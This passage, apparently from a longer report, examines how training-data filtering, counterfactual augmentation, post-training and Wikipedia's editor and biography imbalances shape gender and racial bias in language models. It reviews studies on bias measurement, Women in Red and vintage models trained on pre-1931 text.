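| List of sexual words | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier like the Common Pile's | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Filter for resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |

The classifier removed mentions of women almost three times as often as mentions of men, but it removed so few of either that women's share hardly changed. Women made up only about a fifth of the mentions before any filtering, partly because the method could only identify people listed in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. The Wikipedia filter raised women's share a little, but it can't replace a toxicity filter because it kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

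The toxicity filters affected some groups more than these averages suggest. Among Western women, they removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation. Among women from post-colonial countries, those who worked as models were over-represented in the removed text. A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One of them, a list of sexual words, flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. For transgender people the figure was 77%, compared with 49% for people described as cisgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than others, so the pattern depends on the filter.

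Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep described how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The percentage would probably be lower for filtered text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Pleias accepts this objection and cites it as a reason to prefer warnings and rewriting over removal. If Celadon mistakenly flagged a passage about a minority, the passage would usually stay in the corpus with an unnecessary warning. The warning would do less harm than deletion, but it could still teach a model to treat the group as a delicate subject.

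Another objection to removing toxic text is that a model can't recognise what it wasn't trained on. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) tested this and found that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at identifying toxicity. Such a model would be a poor choice for moderating a forum or labelling the next corpus. Content warnings are meant to avoid the problem by keeping the prejudiced text in the training data and adding an explanation of what is wrong with it. The idea is plausible, but Pleias has not published a test of it.

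### Stereotypes that no single passage contains

Even a perfect toxicity filter would leave most stereotyping in place. "The nurse said that she was tired" is harmless and should score 0 in all five categories. If 80 of 100 sentences about nurses have "she", the filter keeps all 100, and the model still learns to write "she" 80% of the time. A filter that scores one passage at a time can't detect this bias, because it is a property of the whole collection. Such a filter can't detect omissions either. A newspaper that reported on Black residents only when the police arrested them might never print an openly racist sentence, and no filter can flag the weddings and graduations it left out.

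Counterfactual data augmentation tackles the counts directly. A program finds sentences with gendered words, copies them with the words swapped, and adds the copies to the corpus. "The nurse said that she was tired" gains a twin, "The nurse said that he was tired". If the program copies a fraction *f* of the 100 sentences, chosen at random, the share with "she" becomes

$$p = \frac{0.8 + 0.2f}{1 + f}$$

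With no copies the share is 80%. Copying half of the sentences lowers it to 60%, and copying all of them gives an even split. Since training pushes a model towards the proportion in its text, the model's default for nurses should move the same way. The developer has to decide how many sentences to copy. Copying all of them gives an even split for every job, including those held mostly by one sex, so a developer who wants the model to reflect the actual workforce needs a different *f* for each job.

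Swapping gendered words works best on short sentences about no specific person. It fails on "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911", because changing only the pronoun gives "Marie Curie won his second Nobel Prize", and changing the name as well makes the sentence false. A program can avoid such errors by skipping sentences about real people, but it then skips nearly all of Wikipedia's biographies. In English, the program must also distinguish two uses of "her", which becomes "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "I saw her book". In French or German, it must change articles, adjectives and the nouns for many jobs, and roughly a third of Common Corpus is in human languages other than English.

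Adding a gender-swapped copy of a text balances its pronouns but doesn't cancel out its opinions. In the copy of the telegraph item, two young gentlemen have quick fingers and the accounts call for a woman's mind. The original is still in the corpus, so the model is trained on both the claim that women are unsuited to figures and the claim that men are. Race is harder to balance because English has no racial pronouns to swap. A program can swap names typical of Black and white Americans, but doing so in an account of segregation would make the history nonsensical.

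Swapping gendered words also cannot add people who are missing from the text. Changing the pronouns in an article about a male chemist produces a biography of a fictional woman, and a model trained on it learns nothing more about real women. Filling that gap requires new articles about them, like those the volunteers of Women in Red write for Wikipedia.

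## The view that the training text is not the main cause

Levendowski and the builders of open corpora disagree about what to do with free text, but both assume that skewed text skews a model's output. People who accept that models learn from text can still doubt this explanation. The text may describe the world accurately, other sources may contain the same skew, post-training may change the skew, and tests for it often give conflicting results.

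### Three baselines for one occupation

Suppose that women hold 88% of nursing jobs in a country, and that the health ministry hopes to recruit enough men to lower this to 70%. In the training text, 80% of the sentences about nurses use "she". At a temperature of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the model writes "she" 94% of the time.

| Baseline | Women's share | Training text (80%) | Model (94%) |
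|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points too high | 44 points too high |
| The workforce | 88% | 8 points too low | 6 points too high |
| The ministry's ideal | 70% | 10 points too high | 24 points too high |

The text has a smaller share of women than the workforce does, so a developer who balanced it by adding men would make it a less accurate picture of the workforce. Only the amplification, from 80% to 94% in this case, doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

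Researchers use different baselines to measure bias. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two widely used tests, check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that fits a stereotype or to one that reverses it. A model counts as neutral if the stereotype gets the higher probability in 50% of cases, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) explain in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Studies of jobs often compare a model's output with workforce data, usually from the US. Ghosh and Wilson (2025) criticise this reliance on US data in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, their review of 189 papers on AI bias. A model that described another country's workforce correctly could look biased when compared with US figures.

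*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) lists language that misrepresents the distribution of groups in the population among the harms that researchers study. By that standard, a model that portrayed as many male nurses as female ones would also need correcting.

The main reply is that accurate statistics can still harm an individual. Suppose a program translates 100 Finnish sentences into English, each about a different nurse, and 88 of the nurses are women. Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the program has to guess. Always writing "she" gets the most sentences right but is wrong for all 12 men. If the program instead writes "she" at random 88% of the time, its translations match the share of women in the workforce, but it gets only about 79 nurses right and still calls 10 or 11 of the men "she".

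Software can misread a pronoun even when the sentence makes clear who it refers to. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". "She" is the farmer, but software that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. They also describe hiring software that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Even if men hold most of the jobs in question, that doesn't make a particular woman less qualified.

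This reply is strongest when a program makes a decision about a real person. It doesn't settle how many nurses in invented stories should be women, because a wrong guess in a story doesn't misdescribe a real person.

### Corpus and model may both follow society

A language model learns who works in a hospital from its training data, so if society shapes the model's pronouns, it does so mostly through text. The doubt is whether a particular source, such as Wikipedia, causes the bias. Wikipedia has few biographies of women scientists, and a model trained on it may write mostly about male scientists. But newspapers, textbooks and web pages also reflect who worked in laboratories, so the model might have written mostly about men even without Wikipedia.

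To test whether Wikipedia causes the bias, a researcher would train two models that differ only in one feature of their text. One would get the original corpus, and the other would get the same corpus in the same order, but with Wikipedia removed or its biographies balanced. If the two models then wrote about roughly the same number of male scientists, Wikipedia was not the cause. The researcher would have to repeat each run, because Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Rewriting History* even when the data and its order were the same. They attribute the differences to small variations that arise when many chips share the work.

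Researchers have run such experiments on pronouns, though not on Wikipedia's share of a modern corpus. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of models that EleutherAI released with their training data and intermediate versions. The team repeated the last 7% of training for four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They then tested the models on WinoBias, in which a model must choose which of two workers a pronoun refers to. All four models favoured the stereotyped answer less after the change, and the largest switched to favouring the opposite answer.

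The pronouns in the text therefore cause at least part of the bias. But the edit was drastic, affecting 21 billion tokens of every kind of text. Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit during an early stretch of training, changing pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs on which their models already showed bias. This also reduced the bias in models of two sizes, both for jobs held mostly by men and for jobs held mostly by women. They stress that the pronouns they changed were not the only cause.

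Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing Wikipedia itself in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They trained embeddings on Simple English Wikipedia, a smaller edition in plain language, and used the association test to measure how strongly science words were associated with men and arts words with women. They then estimated how much each article contributed to the score, removed the most influential ones and retrained. Removing ten articles cut the score by 40%. Across their experiments on Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, removing random articles made a significant difference in only 2 of 36 cases.

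The influential newspaper articles were mostly predictable. Obituaries of male scientists raised the score, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. So individual articles can cause bias, at least in embeddings. But the corpus in the Wikipedia experiment was entirely Wikipedia, so the result can't be carried over to a model like Olmo 3, which uses very little Wikipedia text.

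A model's training task also affects its bias. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on the same data, some to fill in masked words, as BERT does, and others to predict the next word. It reports that the models that filled in masked words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Both kinds still leaned strongly towards men, which suggests that the shared text influenced the result but did not determine it alone.

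### What post-training changes

Post-training may reverse a gender skew. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without the post-training that chatbots now get. GPT-2 XL made the protagonist a man in 82% of its stories, while the newer models wrote mostly about women. The study suggests post-training as a reason, but the models also differ in size and pretraining text.

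Comparing a model with its own base version removes that problem. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found that post-trained versions of Meta's Llama models recommended jobs with far less gender and country bias than the base models did. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that post-training roughly tripled the odds that Olmo 3 would assume a worker was a woman, although the model's job stereotypes persisted.

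A few lines of arithmetic show how both can be true. Suppose that a base model makes 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers women, and that post-training triples the odds of a woman in both jobs:

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who are women | 80% (odds 4 to 1) | 92% (odds 12 to 1) |
| Engineers who are women | 20% (odds 1 to 4) | 43% (odds 3 to 4) |
| Women overall, with equal numbers of each job | 50% | 68% |
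| Nurses' odds divided by engineers' odds | 16 | 16 |

Post-training has raised the share of women from half to a majority, but the link between women and nursing is as strong as before. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* similarly reports that newer models wrote about more women, but their ranking of jobs from most male to most female stayed close to human stereotypes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in models' output but did not much change how demographic groups ranked. The Llama results are more encouraging because the jobs themselves became more balanced.

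The number of men and women in a chatbot's output is poor evidence about its pretraining text, because post-training can change it. A ranking of jobs by gender that persists through post-training is better evidence, though it still doesn't identify which source the ranking came from. Post-training data is also text, so a skew that first appears at this stage may still come from training text, though not from Wikipedia or Victorian novels.

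### Tests that disagree

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or to whom. Researchers used the term "racial bias" both for embeddings that placed African-American names near unpleasant words and for filters that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The term therefore covered both how people are written about and how their own writing is judged.

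They also distinguish allocational harm, in which a system unfairly denies someone a job or a loan, from representational harm, in which it demeans or ignores a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The criticism seems to have had little effect. Ghosh and Wilson found no working definition of bias in 155 of their 189 papers, and more than half of those had appeared in the previous five years.

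Vague definitions would matter less if a high score on one test predicted harm elsewhere. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked this for the association test. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia for software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and on tweets for software that detects hate speech. They raised or lowered the bias in the embeddings by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the embeddings. They then compared the association score with how much worse the software did for one group than for another.

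Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models. In most conditions, the two measures did not rise together, as they should have if the test predicted behaviour, and in some they moved in opposite directions. The clearest match was on the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, but fastText, a similar method, showed no match on the same task. The researchers advise testing the finished software instead. Their study covered software that classifies text, but not software that writes it.

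Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. For example, one word list linked men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the pronoun task was about doctors and secretaries. When they took the words for the association test from the task itself, they found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns but little for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the choice of data also matters for language models. A bias measure that had predicted behaviour well had no predictive power when the researchers computed it on a different dataset.

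Reducing a bias score can also hide the bias instead of removing it. The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing and had a program sort them into two groups by their debiased embeddings. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original embeddings. "Nurse", for example, was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warn that hiring software could learn from such patterns to favour men, even if it never used an applicant's gender.

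Tests made for language models have similar problems. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared how CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet ranked BERT and related models, including versions that researchers had tried to debias. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. It rose to 0.45 after they repaired or removed faulty sentences, and to 0.67 after they also gave equal weight to four kinds of stereotype, such as personality and behaviour. Some of their scores, from the repaired tests, show how much the choice of test can matter for counterfactual augmentation, the method of adding gender-swapped sentences:

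| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 62% |
| BERT with gender-swapped text | 49% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 60% | 69% |
| RoBERTa with gender-swapped text | 49% | 55% |

A score of 50% is neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The swapped text removed BERT's bias as measured by CrowS-Pairs but did not change it as measured by StereoSet. For RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, it reduced bias on both tests.

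A model can score as biased before it has processed any text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model chose the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs before training, and in 57.5% after 512 training steps. A score a little above 50% is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a stereotype from its corpus.

The association test has a different weakness, in that its result can depend on a small share of the articles. Brunet and colleagues reversed the result by removing 0.07% of the articles in their *New York Times* collection. This was possible partly because the test's word lists include rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy", whose embeddings a few articles can shift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that when a test uses natural text, such as Wikipedia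 articles, it is hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the test.

Unreliable tests weaken the case against Wikipedia and public-domain text, but they don't show that the text is harmless. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn that a low score on one test doesn't prove a model fair, because another test may detect bias that the first one missed. Results that hold across several tests deserve more trust, such as the Pythia pronoun experiment's finding that changing the text reduced bias on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs.

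## How skewed Wikipedia is, and where the skew comes from

The skew in Wikipedia comes from the choices of many thousands of volunteers about whom to describe and what to say about them. Nobody planned it, unlike the pronoun changes in the Pythia experiment. Wikipedia's articles and edit histories are public, so researchers can measure the skew closely and sometimes work out what caused it. Most of their evidence is about Wikipedia's text rather than the models trained on it.

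### Who edits Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, surveys active editors every two years. In 2024, 80% of editors worldwide identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). The total exceeds 100% because people could choose several answers. In the United States, women's share is a little higher, at 16–18%, and has not changed significantly in recent years. The 2024 results are still the latest available, though the foundation sent out its next survey on April 16, 2026, according to its *Community Insights 2026*. Kuntz and Silva assumed that women's share was 9%. Using 14% instead would raise Wikipedia's contribution to their estimate for GPT-3 from 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

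Surveys of this kind may undercount women, who seem less likely to answer them. Women made up 39.9% of the American readers who responded to an early survey of Wikipedia's users, but 49.0% of American readers in a representative survey by Pew. Hill and Shaw (2013) assumed that women who edit are as reluctant to respond as women who read, and raised the estimate of women among US editors from 17.8% to 22.7%. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, also found somewhat more balanced ratios in a separate survey than in the foundation's. But the share of editors who are women may overstate how much of the text women wrote, since in 2009 they were only 6% of the editors with more than 500 edits.

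The foundation also asks American editors about race. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to write articles, compares the answers with the 2020 census and with its own participants:

| | US editors | US population | Wiki Education participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 71% | 56.9% |
| Black or African American | 3% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3.2% | 19.5% | 14.8% |

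Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* reports that 1.1% of US editors in the previous survey were Black and 3.6% were Hispanic. The Black share has since nearly tripled, though with percentages this small, a few extra responses can make a large difference.

### One biography in five

In October 2014, 15.5% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women. Two editors, Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight, responded in July 2015 by founding Women in Red, named after the red links Wikipedia shows where an article doesn't exist yet. Its volunteers list notable women without articles and write the missing biographies. Women's share passed 20% in December 2024, at 408,183 of 2,040,570 biographies (Smith, *Celebrating a Milestone*). By June 20, 2026, it had reached 20.38%, or 435,186 of 2,135,812 (Wikipedia, WikiProject Women in Red).

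Women's share of Wikipedia biographies rises slowly because few biographies are added each year compared with the roughly two million that already exist. In 2025 the total grew by 64,114, and about 28% of that increase was biographies of women. If growth continued this way, women's share would take about 47 years to reach 25% and could never exceed 28%. Even if every new biography from 2026 onwards were about a woman, parity would be almost 20 years away.

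The 2014 percentage is less certain than the recent figures. It came from a research paper that counted 1.4 million biographies, while the later figures come from a database that held only 1.3 million a year later and was probably incomplete until at least 2017.

Sport accounts for much of the gap among younger people. In a 2023 analysis reproduced on the project's page, Andrew Gray counted living people both with and without athletes. The last column is calculated from his totals.

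| Decade of birth | Women, all biographies | Women, without athletes | Athletes' share of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 18.1% | 21.2% | 26% |
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% | 25% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% | 46% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% | 66% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% | 85% |

Among people born in the 1990s who have Wikipedia biographies, athletes outnumber everyone else by more than five to one, and only about a fifth of those athletes are women. Without athletes, the group is evenly split between men and women. That may change as the group ages, because someone who is famous at 30 is more likely to be a singer than a judge, and the professions that bring fame later may have fewer women at the top. Leaving out athletes hardly changes the share of women among people born in the 1930s, most of whom had their careers when few women could reach prominent positions.

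All this makes it hard to say what share of a fair encyclopedia's biographies would be about women. The Signpost (2025) suggests that the ideal ratio may depend on how strict the rules for inclusion are. Hardly anyone listing the 50 most influential people in history would insist on 25 women, because for most of history women had little chance of that kind of influence. An encyclopedia with two million biographies includes many less influential people, so one might expect a more even balance. English Wikipedia's share of women is 30 percentage points below an equal split, but nobody has a reliable figure for how far it is from the share of women among people with enough published coverage to qualify.

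### Separating gender from football

A count of biographies doesn't show whether editors write differently about the women they do include. Comparing the words in men's and women's articles mostly detects that more of the men are footballers. The words most typical of men's biographies include "season", "League" and "club". In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2022) point out that these words reflect the larger number of male footballers, in society and on Wikipedia, rather than editors leaving out women's football careers. The comparison therefore confuses how editors treat women with how they treat athletes.

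Field and colleagues therefore paired each woman with a man who resembled her in other respects. They took 444,045 articles about living people from English Wikipedia in March 2020, leaving out very short ones. They judged resemblance by categories, the labels that editors put on articles. Steve Jobs's article, for example, is in "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc." They compared each woman's categories with those of every man in the sample, giving much more weight to a rare shared category, such as "American short story writers", than to a common one.

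A candidate with many categories will share more of them with anyone, so a plain count favours long, detailed articles. Dividing by the number of categories overcorrects and favours sparse ones. Field and colleagues instead divided by a number between the candidate's own total, *n*, and the average of 9.3:

$$D(n) = 0.7 \times 9.3 + 0.3\,n$$

The divisor is 8.0 for a candidate with 5 categories and 15.5 for one with 30. Having six times as many categories therefore roughly halves the weight of each shared category, whereas dividing by the number of categories would cut it to a sixth. The researchers chose the 0.3 by trying several values on test articles. They then picked the closest man for each woman and discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common. About 60% of the women (64,828) had a good enough match.

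To check the method, the researchers ran it on groups where they expected no bias, such as American football players from Pennsylvania and those from New York, whose articles should read much alike. Of the six matching methods they tried, this one performed best overall. After matching, the words most typical of articles about men were no longer about sport but openly gendered, such as "himself" and "wife".

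The researchers compared racial groups in the same way, but Wikipedia's editors rarely label anyone as white. For example, Barack Obama's article is in a category for African American senators, but George W. Bush's isn't in one for white governors. The researchers therefore used Americans whose articles had no racial label as the comparison group, and estimated that about 90% of them were white.

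| Group | Pairs | Average words: group / matches | Average languages: group / matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64,828 | 669 / 792 | 5.4 / 6.1 |
| African Americans | 8,404 | 943 / 959* | 6.2 / 6.8 |
| Asian Americans | 3,473 | 792 / 854 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| Hispanic Americans | 3,813 | 1,017 / 1,027* | 7.5 / 7.6* |

An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. "Women" here means cisgender women, whom the team compared with cisgender men.

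Articles about women were 16% shorter than those about comparable men. They also had about 14% fewer edits and were a year and a half newer on average, so some of the difference may disappear as editors add to them. Articles about Asian Americans were also newer than the articles they were matched with, but had about as many edits, so it is harder to explain why they are shorter. Field and colleagues noticed that these articles often put information in tables where the matched ones used paragraphs.

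Without matching, articles about all three racial groups seemed significantly longer than those about other Americans. Matching eliminated two of these differences and reversed the one for Asian Americans.

The skew also depends on race and gender in combination. Articles about African American women were available in 1.3 fewer languages than those about comparable American women without a racial label, but in 0.5 more than those about comparable men without one. A study that treated women as a single group would have missed the gap among women. In articles about transgender women and non-binary people, "Personal Life" sections took up 7–9% of the text, compared with 2–3% in matched articles, and often focused on gender identity. This is closer to stereotyping than to a shortage of articles, though the groups were small, with 134 and 127 matched pairs.

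A language model trains on the articles as they are, without matching, so it learns that "he" often appears near "striker" even if editors treat every woman footballer fairly. The raw counts describe this training text, while matching helps to find out what editors do.

Field and colleagues also summarise earlier work, including two studies by Wagner and colleagues (2015 and 2016), which found that articles about women discussed personal relationships more often and that biographies in general linked more often to men than to women. The women who had articles were slightly more notable than the men. Wagner and colleagues interpreted this as a subtle glass ceiling, where very famous people of either sex get an article, but in borderline cases women need a little more fame than men. *Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* found a similar pattern among historical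 figures. The women with articles were more strongly connected to the rest of the network than the men, though the gap was narrowing.

Field and colleagues found that articles about women were shorter than articles about men, whereas most previous studies had found them to be longer. They suggest several reasons for the difference, including their matching method, the removal of very short articles and changes in Wikipedia itself.

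### Professors with and without articles

Studies of existing Wikipedia biographies can't show who is missing. Finding that out requires a full list of people who might qualify for an article. Academics are convenient to study this way because universities publish staff lists and databases count citations. Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019) took this approach with American sociologists. The Signpost (2019) reviewed their work and concluded that it pointed clearly to persistent inequities in coverage.

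Seven years later, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar (2026) found the opposite for biologists. They listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading US research universities. Of the women, 9.36% had a Wikipedia biography, compared with 7.47% of the men, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026). PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that men were significantly more likely to have one until 2018, and that women were ahead by 2022.

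The Women in Red project explains part of the reversal. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0) quotes the study's finding that editors affiliated with the project created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. University courses that teach editing produced another 13. Without the project's 78 articles, only 5.7% of the women would have had a biography, a smaller share than among the men. That calculation probably overstates the project's effect, because other editors might have written some of the articles anyway.

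The women with biographies had shorter careers than the men, with fewer publications and citations. Judged by research output alone, the standard for having a biography in this field is now lower for women than for men, whereas Wagner and colleagues had found it slightly higher for women across Wikipedia as a whole. Part of the difference may come from age, since women were 47% of the assistant professors but only 30% of the full professors. Among professors with similar rank and output, people viewed and edited women's articles as often as men's, and the women's articles tended to be longer.

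Even so, a model trained only on these biographies would learn from more articles about men than women, because the faculties employ far more men. The percentages correspond to 197 women and 278 men with articles. Women are 36% of these professors and 41% of those with articles, so they are over-represented compared with the faculty but under-represented compared with an even split.

Spagert, İnal and Wolf (2026) surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany and checked who had an article on German Wikipedia. After they accounted for publications, awards, press coverage and other factors, women's odds of having one were about 40% higher than men's. Gender made a difference only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. As Bayer and Czarking0 note, the study covers one point in time. It did not test whether campaigns such as Women in Red were responsible for the difference, and its results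 depend on which professors chose to answer.

These two results show that a gap in coverage can close within a few years where volunteers work on it and the people concerned have public records. Professors are a tiny part of Wikipedia, so the results don't contradict the overall figure of 20%. They also don't apply to politicians, business owners or people from before the internet.

### Editors, published sources and society

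Field and colleagues describe three places where the skew could enter. Editors may neglect women or describe them differently. The newspapers and books that editors cite may have done the same first. Or society may have kept women out of the positions that make people notable, and then even an accurate encyclopedia would cover fewer women than men.

Social inequality seems to explain much of the overall shortage of articles about women. Women born in the 1930s, for example, had fewer chances than men to become ministers or professors. But editors also affect the imbalance when they decide which occupations merit articles. They have accepted articles on ordinary professional footballers, a very large and mostly male group. If they were as generous to nurses or schoolteachers, women's share would be higher.

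Two of Wikipedia's rules make its coverage depend on published sources. A person needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources to qualify for an article, and editors may not add their own research. According to a page about an editing event at Georgetown University, women's biographies are scarce because published sources historically excluded women. Newer sources have the same problem. *The media still quote men more often than women* (Hochstrasser, 2026) describes research by Kathryn Shine and two colleagues on Australian health and medical news from 2018 to 2022. Women make up 75% of the country's health workforce, but journalists quoted men more than that share would justify. An editor who relied on those reports would find more to cite about male doctors. Among the German professors, each additional press article raised the odds of having a biography by about 0.5%, so a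 professor with 100 more articles than a colleague would have odds about 65% higher.

The biology figures limit how much of the skew a lack of sources can explain. Editors wrote 163 biographies of women professors in about ten years, and the articles were still there in 2024. Enough material about these women evidently existed, but nobody had used it. There may not be enough material about a businesswoman of 1890 whom the newspapers ignored.

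Comparing language editions can also help isolate the editors' part in the skew. In 912 matched pairs where both people had Spanish Wikipedia articles, the African American's article was 20% shorter on average than the other person's. The English articles about the same people showed no significant difference in length. The people's lives and achievements are the same in both languages, so the gap must come from something about the Spanish edition, such as its editors' interests or the sources available in Spanish. There is also some evidence that editors of English Wikipedia apply the notability rules unevenly by race and gender. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found this in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, a study of articles nominated for deletion.

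It is less clear how much the editors' own gender matters. Women in Red accepts editors of all genders and is concerned only with what they write about. Wiki Education argues that people with different backgrounds notice different gaps, but adds that being a woman doesn't make someone an expert on feminism. In 2024, 58% of its participants were women, and it also deliberately recruits through courses on neglected subjects. A more balanced group of editors would probably write about more women, but the evidence from biology suggests that an organised effort by a small group can have the same effect much sooner.

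The sources of the skew are harder to separate for race. Women in Red can track the share of biographies that are about women because Wikidata lists a gender for nearly everyone. But Wikidata's ethnic group field was filled in for only 3.4% of the articles in Field and colleagues' sample. Relative to their shares of the United States population, Black and Hispanic people are more underrepresented among editors than women are, but no comparable series of biography counts exists to show how this affects the text.

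### What embeddings learn from successive versions

Skewed text does not necessarily produce a skewed model, and few researchers have tested Wikipedia on its own. Brunet and colleagues tested Simple English Wikipedia. In *Is Wikipedia Succeeding in Reducing Gender Bias?*, Schmahl, Viering and colleagues (2020) tested the main English Wikipedia. They trained word embeddings on versions from different years, starting in 2006, and measured how closely words about careers, science, family and the arts were associated with male and female words.

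The embeddings contained familiar stereotypes, with career and science words closer to male words and family words closer to female ones. They were trained only on Wikipedia's articles, so these associations must have come from there. This is direct evidence that embeddings can learn stereotypes from Wikipedia's text, but much weaker evidence about a language model trained mostly on other text.

Wikipedia's gender associations changed modestly over time. Those for science and family seemed to weaken after 2006, but Schmahl and colleagues found changes just as large in random sets of words, so the improvement may just be ordinary drift in the text. Words about the arts became more strongly associated with women. The link between men and careers weakened only in recently written articles. A developer who trains on all of Wikipedia also trains on the older articles, and adding new biographies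 of women doesn't change the wording of those articles.

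## Whether models trained on old texts repeat old prejudices

Old books and newspapers can show how stereotypes change over several generations, which Wikipedia's successive versions can't do because the site has existed only since 2001. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Nikhil Garg and three colleagues at Stanford University used printed text to follow stereotypes in the United States through the 20th century.

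Garg and colleagues used separate word embeddings for each decade. In each set, they measured whether the word for an occupation was closer to words for women, such as "she" and "mother", or to words for men, and compared the result with women's share of that occupation in the US census. Changes in the embeddings closely tracked changes in the workforce, so as women's share of an occupation rose, the word for it tended to move towards the words for women. In the Google News embeddings that paired "nurse" with "surgeon", the gender associations of occupation words also correlated strongly with modern employment figures, according to a later review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*.

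Stanford News (2018) reports that in the first half of the 20th century, words such as "intelligent" and "logical" were closer to words for men. From the 1960s, the decade of the women's movement, they moved closer to words for women every decade, though a gap remained. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in the 1910s were words for cruelty and barbarism. By the 1990s, after immigration from Asia had risen sharply, they were words for passivity and reserve, which are less hostile but still stereotypes.

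This is good evidence that old text contains the associations of its time and that software can learn them. But an embedding doesn't generate text, so it can't show what a language model trained on old text would write.

### A 1930 model and its modern twin

The cleanest test would compare a language model trained on old text with an otherwise identical one trained on modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released such a pair in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). The first, talkie-1930, is a vintage language model, meaning one trained only on text from before a chosen date. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of public-domain English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

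The second model was trained on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The team lists it as talkie-web-13b-base on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model has the same architecture as talkie-1930 and was trained with the same amount of computation. The team provides it for controlled comparisons.

Unlike GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o, the two talkie base models differ only in their training text. A researcher could give both models the prompt "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. If talkie-1930 gave "she" 97% and the twin gave it 85%, the 12-point difference would come from the training text. The researcher could repeat this for jobs that existed in both periods and, like Garg and colleagues, compare each model with the workforce of its own time. The comparison might show that some of the difference reflects who did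 which jobs in 1930.

Even the two models in this pair differ in more than the date of their training text. The old corpus consists of printed works, while FineWeb contains web pages of every kind, so the models also learned from different genres. The old corpus also contains scanning errors. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine-read pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model that learns less from its text may also pick up weaker stereotypes, so talkie-1930 could look fairer than its corpus.

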